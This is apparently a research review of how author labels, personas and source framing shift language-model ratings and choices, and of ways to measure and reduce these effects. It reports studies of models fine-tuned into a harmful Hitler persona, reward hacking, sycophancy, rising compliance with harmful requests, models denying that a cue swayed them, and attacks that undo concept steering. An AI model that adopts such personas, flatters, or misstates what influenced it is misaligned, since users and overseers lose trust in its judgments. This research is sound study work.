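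Describing the physician as bold or cautious had no consistent effect. Two models chose "emergency" more often when the physician was cautious than when the physician was bold, and two others chose it less often, so a hospital couldn't rely on the word "cautious" to make a system more careful.

### More depth, less obedience

Multiple-choice tests miss much of what an expert label does because they don't measure how the answer is written. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions both with a generic expert label and without one, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers out of 5. Accuracy was 4.05 with and without the label. The label raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. It barely changed the overall score on requests for advice, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.33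 on requests for an explanation, where plain language matters more.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a larger drop in scores in newer models. They took requests in which real users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions included the same strict rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

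| Model | Factual correctness | Expert depth | Following the strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −28.9 |

A language model used checklists to judge correctness and depth, so a more professional style may have influenced those scores. Ordinary software checked whether answers followed the strict rules, so the losses in the last column, which occurred in all eight models, are harder to dispute.

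Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to invent specific details, such as references to studies, but their own results support this only weakly. The score for avoiding unsupported details changed by between −2.5 and +0.9 points, and it rose slightly in two models. The drop in instruction-following is a more serious problem for anyone who feeds a model's answers into other software, because an answer in the wrong format may be useless even if it sounds expert.

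## Does naming the author change how a model judges the same text?

Naming the author changes the score a model gives to the same text. The change is usually a few per cent of the scale, but it can be very large on political subjects. There is much less evidence that naming the author changes what a model does with the text, such as whether it corrects a mistake.

Source framing means telling a model who wrote the text it is judging. It matters because people now use models to grade essays, screen job applicants and review research. Popov (2026) notes in *Same Text, Different Filename* that leading economics journals adopted an AI tool this year to check manuscripts before publication.

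### Statements by "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements of "the right position" on 24 subjects, from vaccination mandates to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no author, an unspecified AI, one of the four models, a person of no stated nationality, or a person from China, France or the United States. Their preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, gives the results by model and subject.

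With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge, and mostly around 95%. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against an ideological divide between models from different countries. But each statement was a position that one of the models had endorsed, so the result shows only that the four models endorse similar things, and they might still disagree about a wider range of opinions. Because agreement started so high, naming an author could lower the scores far more than it could raise them.

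When the prompt named the author as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by an average of 6.2 points out of 100. The next table compares the effect of that label on three political subjects (Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza) with the effect of an AI label on all 24 subjects. Both columns show the change in points from ratings with no author named.

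| Model | "A person from China", political subjects | An unspecified AI, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.53 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.34 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.85 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.60 |

The political average combines very different results. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on Gaza. Given that average and the equal number of statements on each subject, its agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points. There was no visible fall on environmental subjects.

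Germani and Spitale explain this pattern by arguing that the models expect people to share their government's views and judge the text against those views. For example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't match the American system. General distrust of Chinese authors would instead have lowered scores on every subject.

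These are selected examples, and a model's explanation doesn't always describe what caused its score. But the examples suggest that the models sometimes rated how well a statement fitted its author when asked how far they agreed with it. Germani and Spitale also consider whether the scores came from post-training that rewarded the models for caution on political subjects or for repeating official positions.

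### Names on newer models

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2026, Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four of his own unpublished documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Across 10,944 scores, the name Chen made no difference on average with GPT-6.1 Sol and lowered scores by about 0.05 points with the other two.

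This doesn't show that the political effect has gone away. A surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality, and the essay was about junior chess in Wales, a topic on which governments aren't expected to have a position.

Some effects on single documents were also larger than the averages, so an average near zero is poor evidence that a particular author will get a fair score. Gemini 4 Argon scored Chen 0.35 points below Sergey on a passage from a popular book and 0.24 above him on an exam answer in economic theory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored Chen higher on the exam answer, by 0.22. A stereotype about mathematical ability might explain the higher exam scores, but four documents are too few to establish it.

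### "Your own" work and somebody else's

Researchers have long suspected that models used as judges favour their own work. This is hard to measure, since a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. Hiding the author's name doesn't isolate the bias either, because leading models can recognise their own output without a label, as Mahbub and Feng (2025) report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

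Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided both problems by removing the model's writing from the test. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements, such as a setting or an event, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored each other's selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. With no labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. The difference shrank to 0.003 points once the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores and accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

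With labels added, selections marked "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those marked "another language model", and whether the label was true made no detectable difference. All ten models favoured the "own" label, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 scored work labelled as its own higher than it had without labels and scored the rest about the same, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

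When the researchers repeated the test on research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label doesn't raise every score. Perhaps feasibility scores fell because judges rate more novel proposals as harder to carry out.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. They asked models to rate the reliability of an answer from 1 to 7, attributing the same answer to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Averaged over 40 model versions, the answer scored 0.105 points higher when labelled as the model's own than when labelled as another model's, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.157. The effect may be smaller than the 0.43 because a proposed answer gives a judge more information to assess than a list of story elements, but the models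 and prompts also differed.

In Germani and Spitale's experiment, by contrast, three of the four models agreed less with statements when the prompt named the model itself as the author. Popov found no consistent preference for a judge's own brand on the documents he tested. Wording probably explains some of the difference between these results. Chae and colleagues used the phrase "your own", while Germani and Spitale used descriptions such as "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", which name a country as well as a model. Under that description, DeepSeek's agreement with one statement on Taiwan fell from 50% to 0%, and it again cited the One-China policy. Claude may take a filename containing "Claude" to mean little more than that a machine wrote the document.

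### When the rating changes but the decision doesn't

Satla and Nagaraj also gave models wrong answers and recorded whether the models corrected them. In the matched comparison, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself or to another model.

This is compatible with the difference in ratings, because a decision usually depends on whether a rating reaches a threshold. Suppose a system accepts any answer with an average rating of at least 5. An own-source label that adds 0.105 points raises a clearly wrong answer from 1.8 to about 1.9, which the system still rejects, and a borderline answer from 4.95 to 5.055, which it now accepts. If the averages for 1,000 answers were spread evenly between 1 and 7, the label would cause the system to accept about 17 more of them. The label would change many more decisions if most averages were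 close to 5, or if the system had to choose between two answers of nearly equal quality.

A small average change can also hide larger changes in single ratings. Popov found that three values made up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores, so a label mostly changes how often the model picks one value instead of another. An average rise of 0.105 could mean that about one rating in ten goes up by a whole point and the rest stay the same.

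Satla and Nagaraj leave open two explanations for the perfect corrections. The label may affect only the rating a model expresses, not the rule it uses to choose an answer. Or the label may affect both, but the errors were so obvious that the evidence outweighed the label.

If a model makes no errors on a test, the result can't show whether the label has no effect or the test is too easy to reveal one. Suppose attributing a mistake to the model itself lowers the log odds of correcting it by 0.5. For an obvious mistake that the model would otherwise correct 99.9% of the time, the rate falls to 99.8%. In about 1,000 trials, that is roughly two failures instead of one, and either count could easily be zero by chance. For a subtle mistake that the model would otherwise correct half the time, the same reduction in log odds lowers the rate to 38%, which a test of that size would detect.

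Even for obvious mistakes, a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The comparison used 1,073 responses under the "own" label, which would put the limit at 0.3% if they were independent, but many came from the same model answering the same prompt. Counting each of the 34 versions once would put the limit above 8%. Satla and Nagaraj give no interval because their method resamples the observed differences, which were all zero.

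Better evidence comes from 60 public reasoning questions, on which models did make mistakes. When the prompt showed 18 model versions a wrong answer and attributed it to the model itself, their final accuracy was 0.11 percentage points higher than when it attributed the answer to another model. The interval ran from −1.25 to 1.45, which rules out a large effect on questions like these. Compared with an anonymous wrong answer, though, the "own" label lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval that just excluded zero. This is weak evidence that models are slightly worse at correcting mistakes attributed to them.

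### Human or AI

Most models score a text slightly lower when its label names an AI instead of a person. In a second experiment, Popov had three models write 90 texts and score them under different filenames. All three scored the texts lower when the filename contained an AI's name instead of a human name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10.

The same preference affects which sources a model cites. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied retrieval systems, in which a search engine finds documents and a model uses them to write an answer with citations. For each question, only one document contained the answer. In one version of the experiment, people had written all the documents, but the researchers labelled the one with the answer as human and the others as AI, then swapped the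 labels.

| Model | Correct citations, answer labelled human | Correct citations, answer labelled AI | Correct answers, answer labelled human | Correct answers, answer labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

The labels changed the citations much more than the answers. As with the ratings and corrections, a label can affect one part of a model's output and not another. The effect still matters because readers use citations to check answers, and a wrong citation sends them to a document that doesn't support the answer, even when the answer is correct. These are old models, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, was the least affected.

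### Strong and weak CVs

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested whether an author's prestige changes the scores models give. Four models scored scientific abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including grammar and the clarity of the research question. The models then scored the abstracts again with an invented CV for the first author, either impressive or weak. Another experiment replaced the author with a famous researcher in the field.

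Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, was generally the least affected. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they encode more information about authors and institutions, but their study compared only four models, none newer than 2024.

The method probably exaggerates the effects. Many abstracts already had top marks that a strong CV couldn't raise, so the detailed analysis of strong CVs and famous names used only the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts. The analysis of weak CVs used only the highest-scoring tenth. But any change to a prompt can move scores a little at random, and abstracts at the bottom are then more likely to go up and those at the top to go down. The experiment had no control, such as adding an irrelevant paragraph instead of a CV, to show how much of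 the change came from this selection.

### When the author is fair evidence

People reasonably trust some sources more than others. Satla and Nagaraj accept that a source's verified track record can justify more trust, but the labels in their experiment could not, because the researchers assigned them. A model can't detect that a label is false, so a small response to one isn't irrational in itself. Whether the response is justified depends largely on what the model has to decide and what the text already shows.

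A source's name should affect a judgment less as the text provides more evidence. Suppose past checks have confirmed 80% of one laboratory's results and 40% of another's. A judge who sees only a one-line summary of a new result should give it more credence if it comes from the first laboratory. Now suppose the judge also sees the data, which are 1,000 times as likely if the result is real as if it is not. The probability that the result is real becomes 99.98% for the first laboratory and 99.85% for the second. The difference between the laboratories falls from 40 percentage points to about 0.1.

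For some questions, the source should make no difference. An abstract's grammar is the same whoever wrote it, and so is the writing quality of Popov's documents. Text written by a person might generally be more reliable than text written by an AI, but the model's task in the retrieval experiment was to cite the document that contained the answer, which it could check by reading.

DeepSeek's rating of the Taiwan statement is even harder to defend. The argument was the same in both versions, and the author's nationality doesn't justify a drop from 85% agreement to none. If anything, people usually find a claim more credible when it goes against what the speaker's side is expected to say. The rating would make sense if DeepSeek were answering a different question, such as how likely a person from China is to have written the statement.

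Even an accurate generalisation can be the wrong basis for judging a text. If essays from one school are worse on average, a teacher who marks down a pupil's essay because of the school penalises that pupil for other people's work, when the teacher could read the essay and judge it directly.

### Mixture or learned association?

The mixture formula, in which a label changes how much weight each possible source of the text gets, could explain these results if the label changed whose judgment the model gave. For instance, mentioning China might give more weight to official Chinese sources, and DeepSeek would then give a verdict that such a source might give. DeepSeek's references to the One-China policy fit this explanation, as does the lack of an effect on environmental subjects.

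But the examples fit a learned association at least as well. In that case, the model still judges as itself, but uses what it has learned about the views of people in a country. DeepSeek's explanation described what a Chinese person should think, but wasn't written from that person's point of view. Grok 2 likewise treated the healthcare statement as out of place in America, without arguing against public healthcare as an American opponent might. Both accounts rely on associations between countries and opinions, so the ratings alone can't distinguish them. Asking an unrelated question after the rating could help, because a change of speaker should affect that answer too, while an association with the text's author should not.

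The mixture formula explains less of the other results. An author's weak CV doesn't suggest that the judge is a weak scientist. More likely, models have learned to associate credentials with quality, or have picked up the habits of human reviewers. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees rated the same paper higher when a Nobel laureate's name was on it. The preference for work labelled "your own" is harder to trace. It could come from post-training or from text in which people defend their own work, and Chae and colleagues consider it an open question how models represent the difference between themselves and others.

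## How can unwanted effects of labels be detected and reduced?

Researchers can detect a label's effect by comparing a model's answers with and without the label. Answers also change for other reasons, so a test that ignores those reasons will overestimate the effect. If the effect is real, users can hide the label, or developers can train the model to respond to it less. Either remedy may also keep the model from using information that it should use.

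### Measuring the effect

The same prompt can produce different answers because of random sampling, and adding even irrelevant words can change the answers further. A fair test of a label therefore repeats the prompt unchanged and also runs it with a neutral edit of about the same length as the label.

In a hypothetical example, a college uses a model to pass or fail 200 essays. The model passes 120 when the essays have no label. The table compares this run with three others.

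| Further run | Pass became fail | Fail became pass | Total changed | Essays passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 6 | 6 | 12 | 120 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 12 | 10 | 22 | 118 |
| Author's school named | 24 | 6 | 30 | 102 |

Rerunning the same prompt changes 12 verdicts, adding an irrelevant sentence changes 22, and adding the school's name changes 30. The name changes only eight more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who compared only the first and last runs would attribute all 30 changes to the name.

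The direction of the changes is more revealing, because adding the irrelevant sentence changes verdicts almost equally in both directions, while 24 of the 30 changes under the school's name are from pass to fail. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 700 experiments. The best estimate of the label's effect is the difference between 118 passes and 102, or 8% of the essays.

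Real tests have gone wrong in the same way. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer to 14.1%. They then repeated a published study of how two Llama models respond to a patient's gender and style of writing, this time comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect, none for gender and all for expressive language in the smaller model.

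In Yang and colleagues' study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than random sampling produces, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with paraphrases. Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt would therefore not have been enough.

Gender may still have an effect despite these results. The repeated study had only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than it should be. Counting changed answers also misses smaller shifts. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for most of the biographies, so its answers changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.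 Tests should therefore use the model's probabilities when they are available.

Some cues change a model's choices far more than random variation does. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options on three tests, first with no cue and then with a short cue favouring each option in turn. The cues shifted choices by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the test, while repeating the original prompts shifted them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Most of the cues openly favoured one side, so a source label alone may well have a smaller effect.

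Testing cues in both directions also revealed effects that a single cue would miss. On two of the tests, about 40% of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue were easier to push one way than the other. Some cues backfired, moving the model's choice away from the option they favoured. Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Asking a model about a label therefore cannot replace testing the prompt with cues in both directions.

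### Hiding the author and fixing the criteria

The simplest way to reduce the effect of labels when a model judges texts is blind judging, removing the author's name and any other sign of identity before the model sees the text. The University of Zurich's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025) lists this first among the precautions Germani and Spitale recommend. They also suggest running the question with and without the source or checking with a second model, scoring against fixed criteria, and having a person review the result.

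Blind judging removes information about the source's track record, even where that is fair evidence. It also leaves clues to the source in the text, such as dialect or the places it mentions. And it doesn't make the judge neutral. With no author named, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 56% for Grok 2's statements on Taiwan and 92% for its own, according to *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*.

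Checking one model's answers against a second model's helps only if the two don't share the same bias. All four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with statements labelled as coming from a person from China, so comparing two of them could have missed the bias.

Germani and Spitale suggest scoring texts on evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, with a brief explanation of each score. These criteria fit a political essay, but they leave out qualities such as originality and would suit a poem or a lab report badly. Their experiment used a single agreement rating, so it doesn't show that fixed criteria reduce the bias. Sajeva and Merialdo's judges had ten fixed criteria, and their scores still changed with the author's CV, although the study probably exaggerated the size of the change. The explanations also offer little protection, because models often denied the influence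 of a cue that had changed their choice.

Human review takes time, and reviewers who can see the author's name may share the model's bias, like the referees who favoured a Nobel laureate's paper. Reviewers should therefore not see the name either.

### Contrary facts in the prompt

Hiding a label doesn't help when fine-tuning has already built a persona into the model. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts about Hitler, then tried to reverse the effect by adding contrary facts to the prompt. They used sample answers that only an AI would give, such as that it has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses.

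After two rounds of training, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary facts restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five rounds, these figures were 99% and 14%. If training had lowered the alignment score from 90 to 50, for example, the facts would raise it to about 77 after two rounds and 56 after five.

Log odds help explain the difference. An identity rate of 71% corresponds to log odds of 0.9, and 99% to 4.6. To bring both models to the same identity rate, the contrary facts would have to reduce the odds on the persona by a factor about 40 times larger after five rounds than after two.

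A few contrary facts in the prompt can also be worse than none. After one or two rounds of training, the model identified as Hitler more often with four or eight such facts than with none, and less often only with more than eight. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format brought out the persona because it resembled the training data, and that it took more facts for the content to outweigh this effect.

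Format mattered even more in a gated model. Contrary facts inside the marker tags reduced its rate of identifying as Hitler from 60% to zero. Contrary facts without the tags showed no sign of reducing the rate, which was 72%. With roughly 100 answers per condition, the rise from 60% could be chance.

### Training a model to ignore added context

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way with or without added context. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to persona induction in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They recorded the model's answer to each question by itself, then put 4 to 32 facts about Hitler before the question and trained the model to give the recorded answer. They used 200 such pairs, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. Training took about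 12 minutes.

Three other versions matched values inside the network instead of the answer. One matched the main activations, another matched the activations within the feed-forward layers (one of the two types of processing step in each layer), and the third matched the attention weights. The table shows the results for 24 harmful and 20 harmless personas with 32 facts in the prompt. Hitler was the only persona used in training.

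| What training matched | Harmful figures: identity adoption | Harmful figures: alignment | Harmless figures: identity adoption | Harmless figures: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| Answers | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Feed-forward activations | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Attention weights | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Main activations | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

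Matching the answers eliminated every persona, including the 43 that were new to the model. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result. The model had evidently learned a general rule not to adopt anyone's persona based on biographical facts.

The perfect scores are limited evidence because the test had only four questions, all of them among the 19 used in training. The experiment therefore shows that the training carries over to new people, but it did not test new questions. Every version of the method also failed on one arrangement of the persona prompt.

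Gautam and colleagues also used the method to stop misalignment from returning when a model is given its inoculation prompt. They trained inoculated models to respond the same way with the prompt as without it, and misalignment with the prompt fell to nearly zero.

General ability barely changed, but making one behaviour more stable could damage another. When the researchers trained a model to stay calm after repeated rejection by the user, it went from complying with 49% of harmful requests to 87%. They suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

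A more basic risk is that the answer a model gives without the label may itself be bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting loopholes), but they usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced the models' tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer.

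Choosing training answers by agreement can strengthen a fault. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers, and developers generate three answers to each question and train it on whichever kind is in the majority. About 65% of the training answers will then be flattering. If the model had flattered the user in only 40% of its answers, the share would fall to about 35%.

Africa and Mani found that training on a model's own answers, even without selecting among them, accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults, while selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Before training a model to ignore labels, developers should check that the answers it gives without labels are worth copying, and they should then test the trained model for faults that the training didn't target.

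### Setting the source through a separate channel

Castillo and colleagues gave the model information about the upcoming text through a separate input, to try to stop whoever writes the context from controlling the weights in the mixture formula. If that input specifies the source f, the model can predict p(token | context, f) directly, without weighting by p(f | context).

Their model, Mancelle-3B, has an encoder that reads a list of features the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have, and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output, but no information passes from the text back to the encoder. The list uses a vocabulary of 844 features, which the researchers built by grouping features that a sparse autoencoder had found in another model.

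A model has no reason to use such a channel if the earlier text already reveals what comes next. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the training documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and, at 15% of the boundaries, attached a continuation from somewhere else. If a recipe suddenly turns into a football report, for example, only the channel can warn the model. In information theory, the most that the channel can reduce the average prediction error is

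I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

C is the earlier text, F is the features, and Y is the next segment. H is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the model has the information after the vertical bar. Splicing documents together makes Y harder to predict from C alone, which increases how much F can help the model predict Y.

To test the channel, the researchers steered models towards 50 concepts and added text that another program had optimised to cancel the steering. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score when the researchers derived the features from examples of the concept, and 88% when they used a one-sentence description. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which were steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

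Part of that gap comes from training on steered text, not from the channel. Pythia, an older model of similar size, kept 85% of its score after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations with the concept in the prompt. But a program that learned from repeated attempts defeated 21 of Pythia's 47 successfully steered concepts, compared with 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. The fairest comparison is between two models of about 400 million parameters with the same training data. After the various attacks, the one with the channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, and the one without it scored at most 0.83.

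Labelling enough text for this method to train a model without repetition would take about half as much computing power as pretraining itself. The researchers instead reused their data nearly ten times, and they blame this repetition for their model scoring slightly lower than Pythia on the MMLU exam (35.0% against 38.6%). Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training, scored 57.0%. The channel also gives little protection against someone who can alter the model's internal activations.

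When nobody sets the channel, the model fills it with features it predicts from the text, so the text again influences the weights. Even when the channel is fixed, the answer can still depend on the context, because the model predicts p(token | context, f). Castillo and colleagues steered towards concepts, not sources or people, so it is not yet known whether setting the channel to the Assistant would keep the model answering as the Assistant when given 32 facts about Hitler.

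### Which labels should a model ignore?

A model that ignored all labels couldn't be misled by them, but it also couldn't write in a requested style or give more weight to a reliable source. It would also fail Mukherjee and colleagues' questions, whose answers depend on the country in the label.

Suppressing personas can also remove useful behaviour. Kim and colleagues found almost no misalignment when models fully adopted harmless figures, so preventing a model from answering as Marie Curie removes something useful and makes the model little safer. None of Gautam and colleagues' methods removed the harmful personas while keeping the harmless ones. Matching attention weights came closest to preserving good answers from harmless figures, but it reduced adoption of both harmful and harmless personas by nearly half.

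A separate channel for setting style is a better compromise in principle, because it lets someone choose a style deliberately while reducing the influence of text pasted into the prompt. But if only the developer can set the channel, a user with a good reason to want a different style may have less power to get one than before.

For consistency training, developers could include pairs in which the answer should change with the label. An essay's grammar score should stay the same when the author's name changes, but the name of the agency that releases census figures should change with the country. A model that ignores every label would get a perfect score on a test with only pairs whose answers should stay the same, even though it would get every pair of the other kind wrong.
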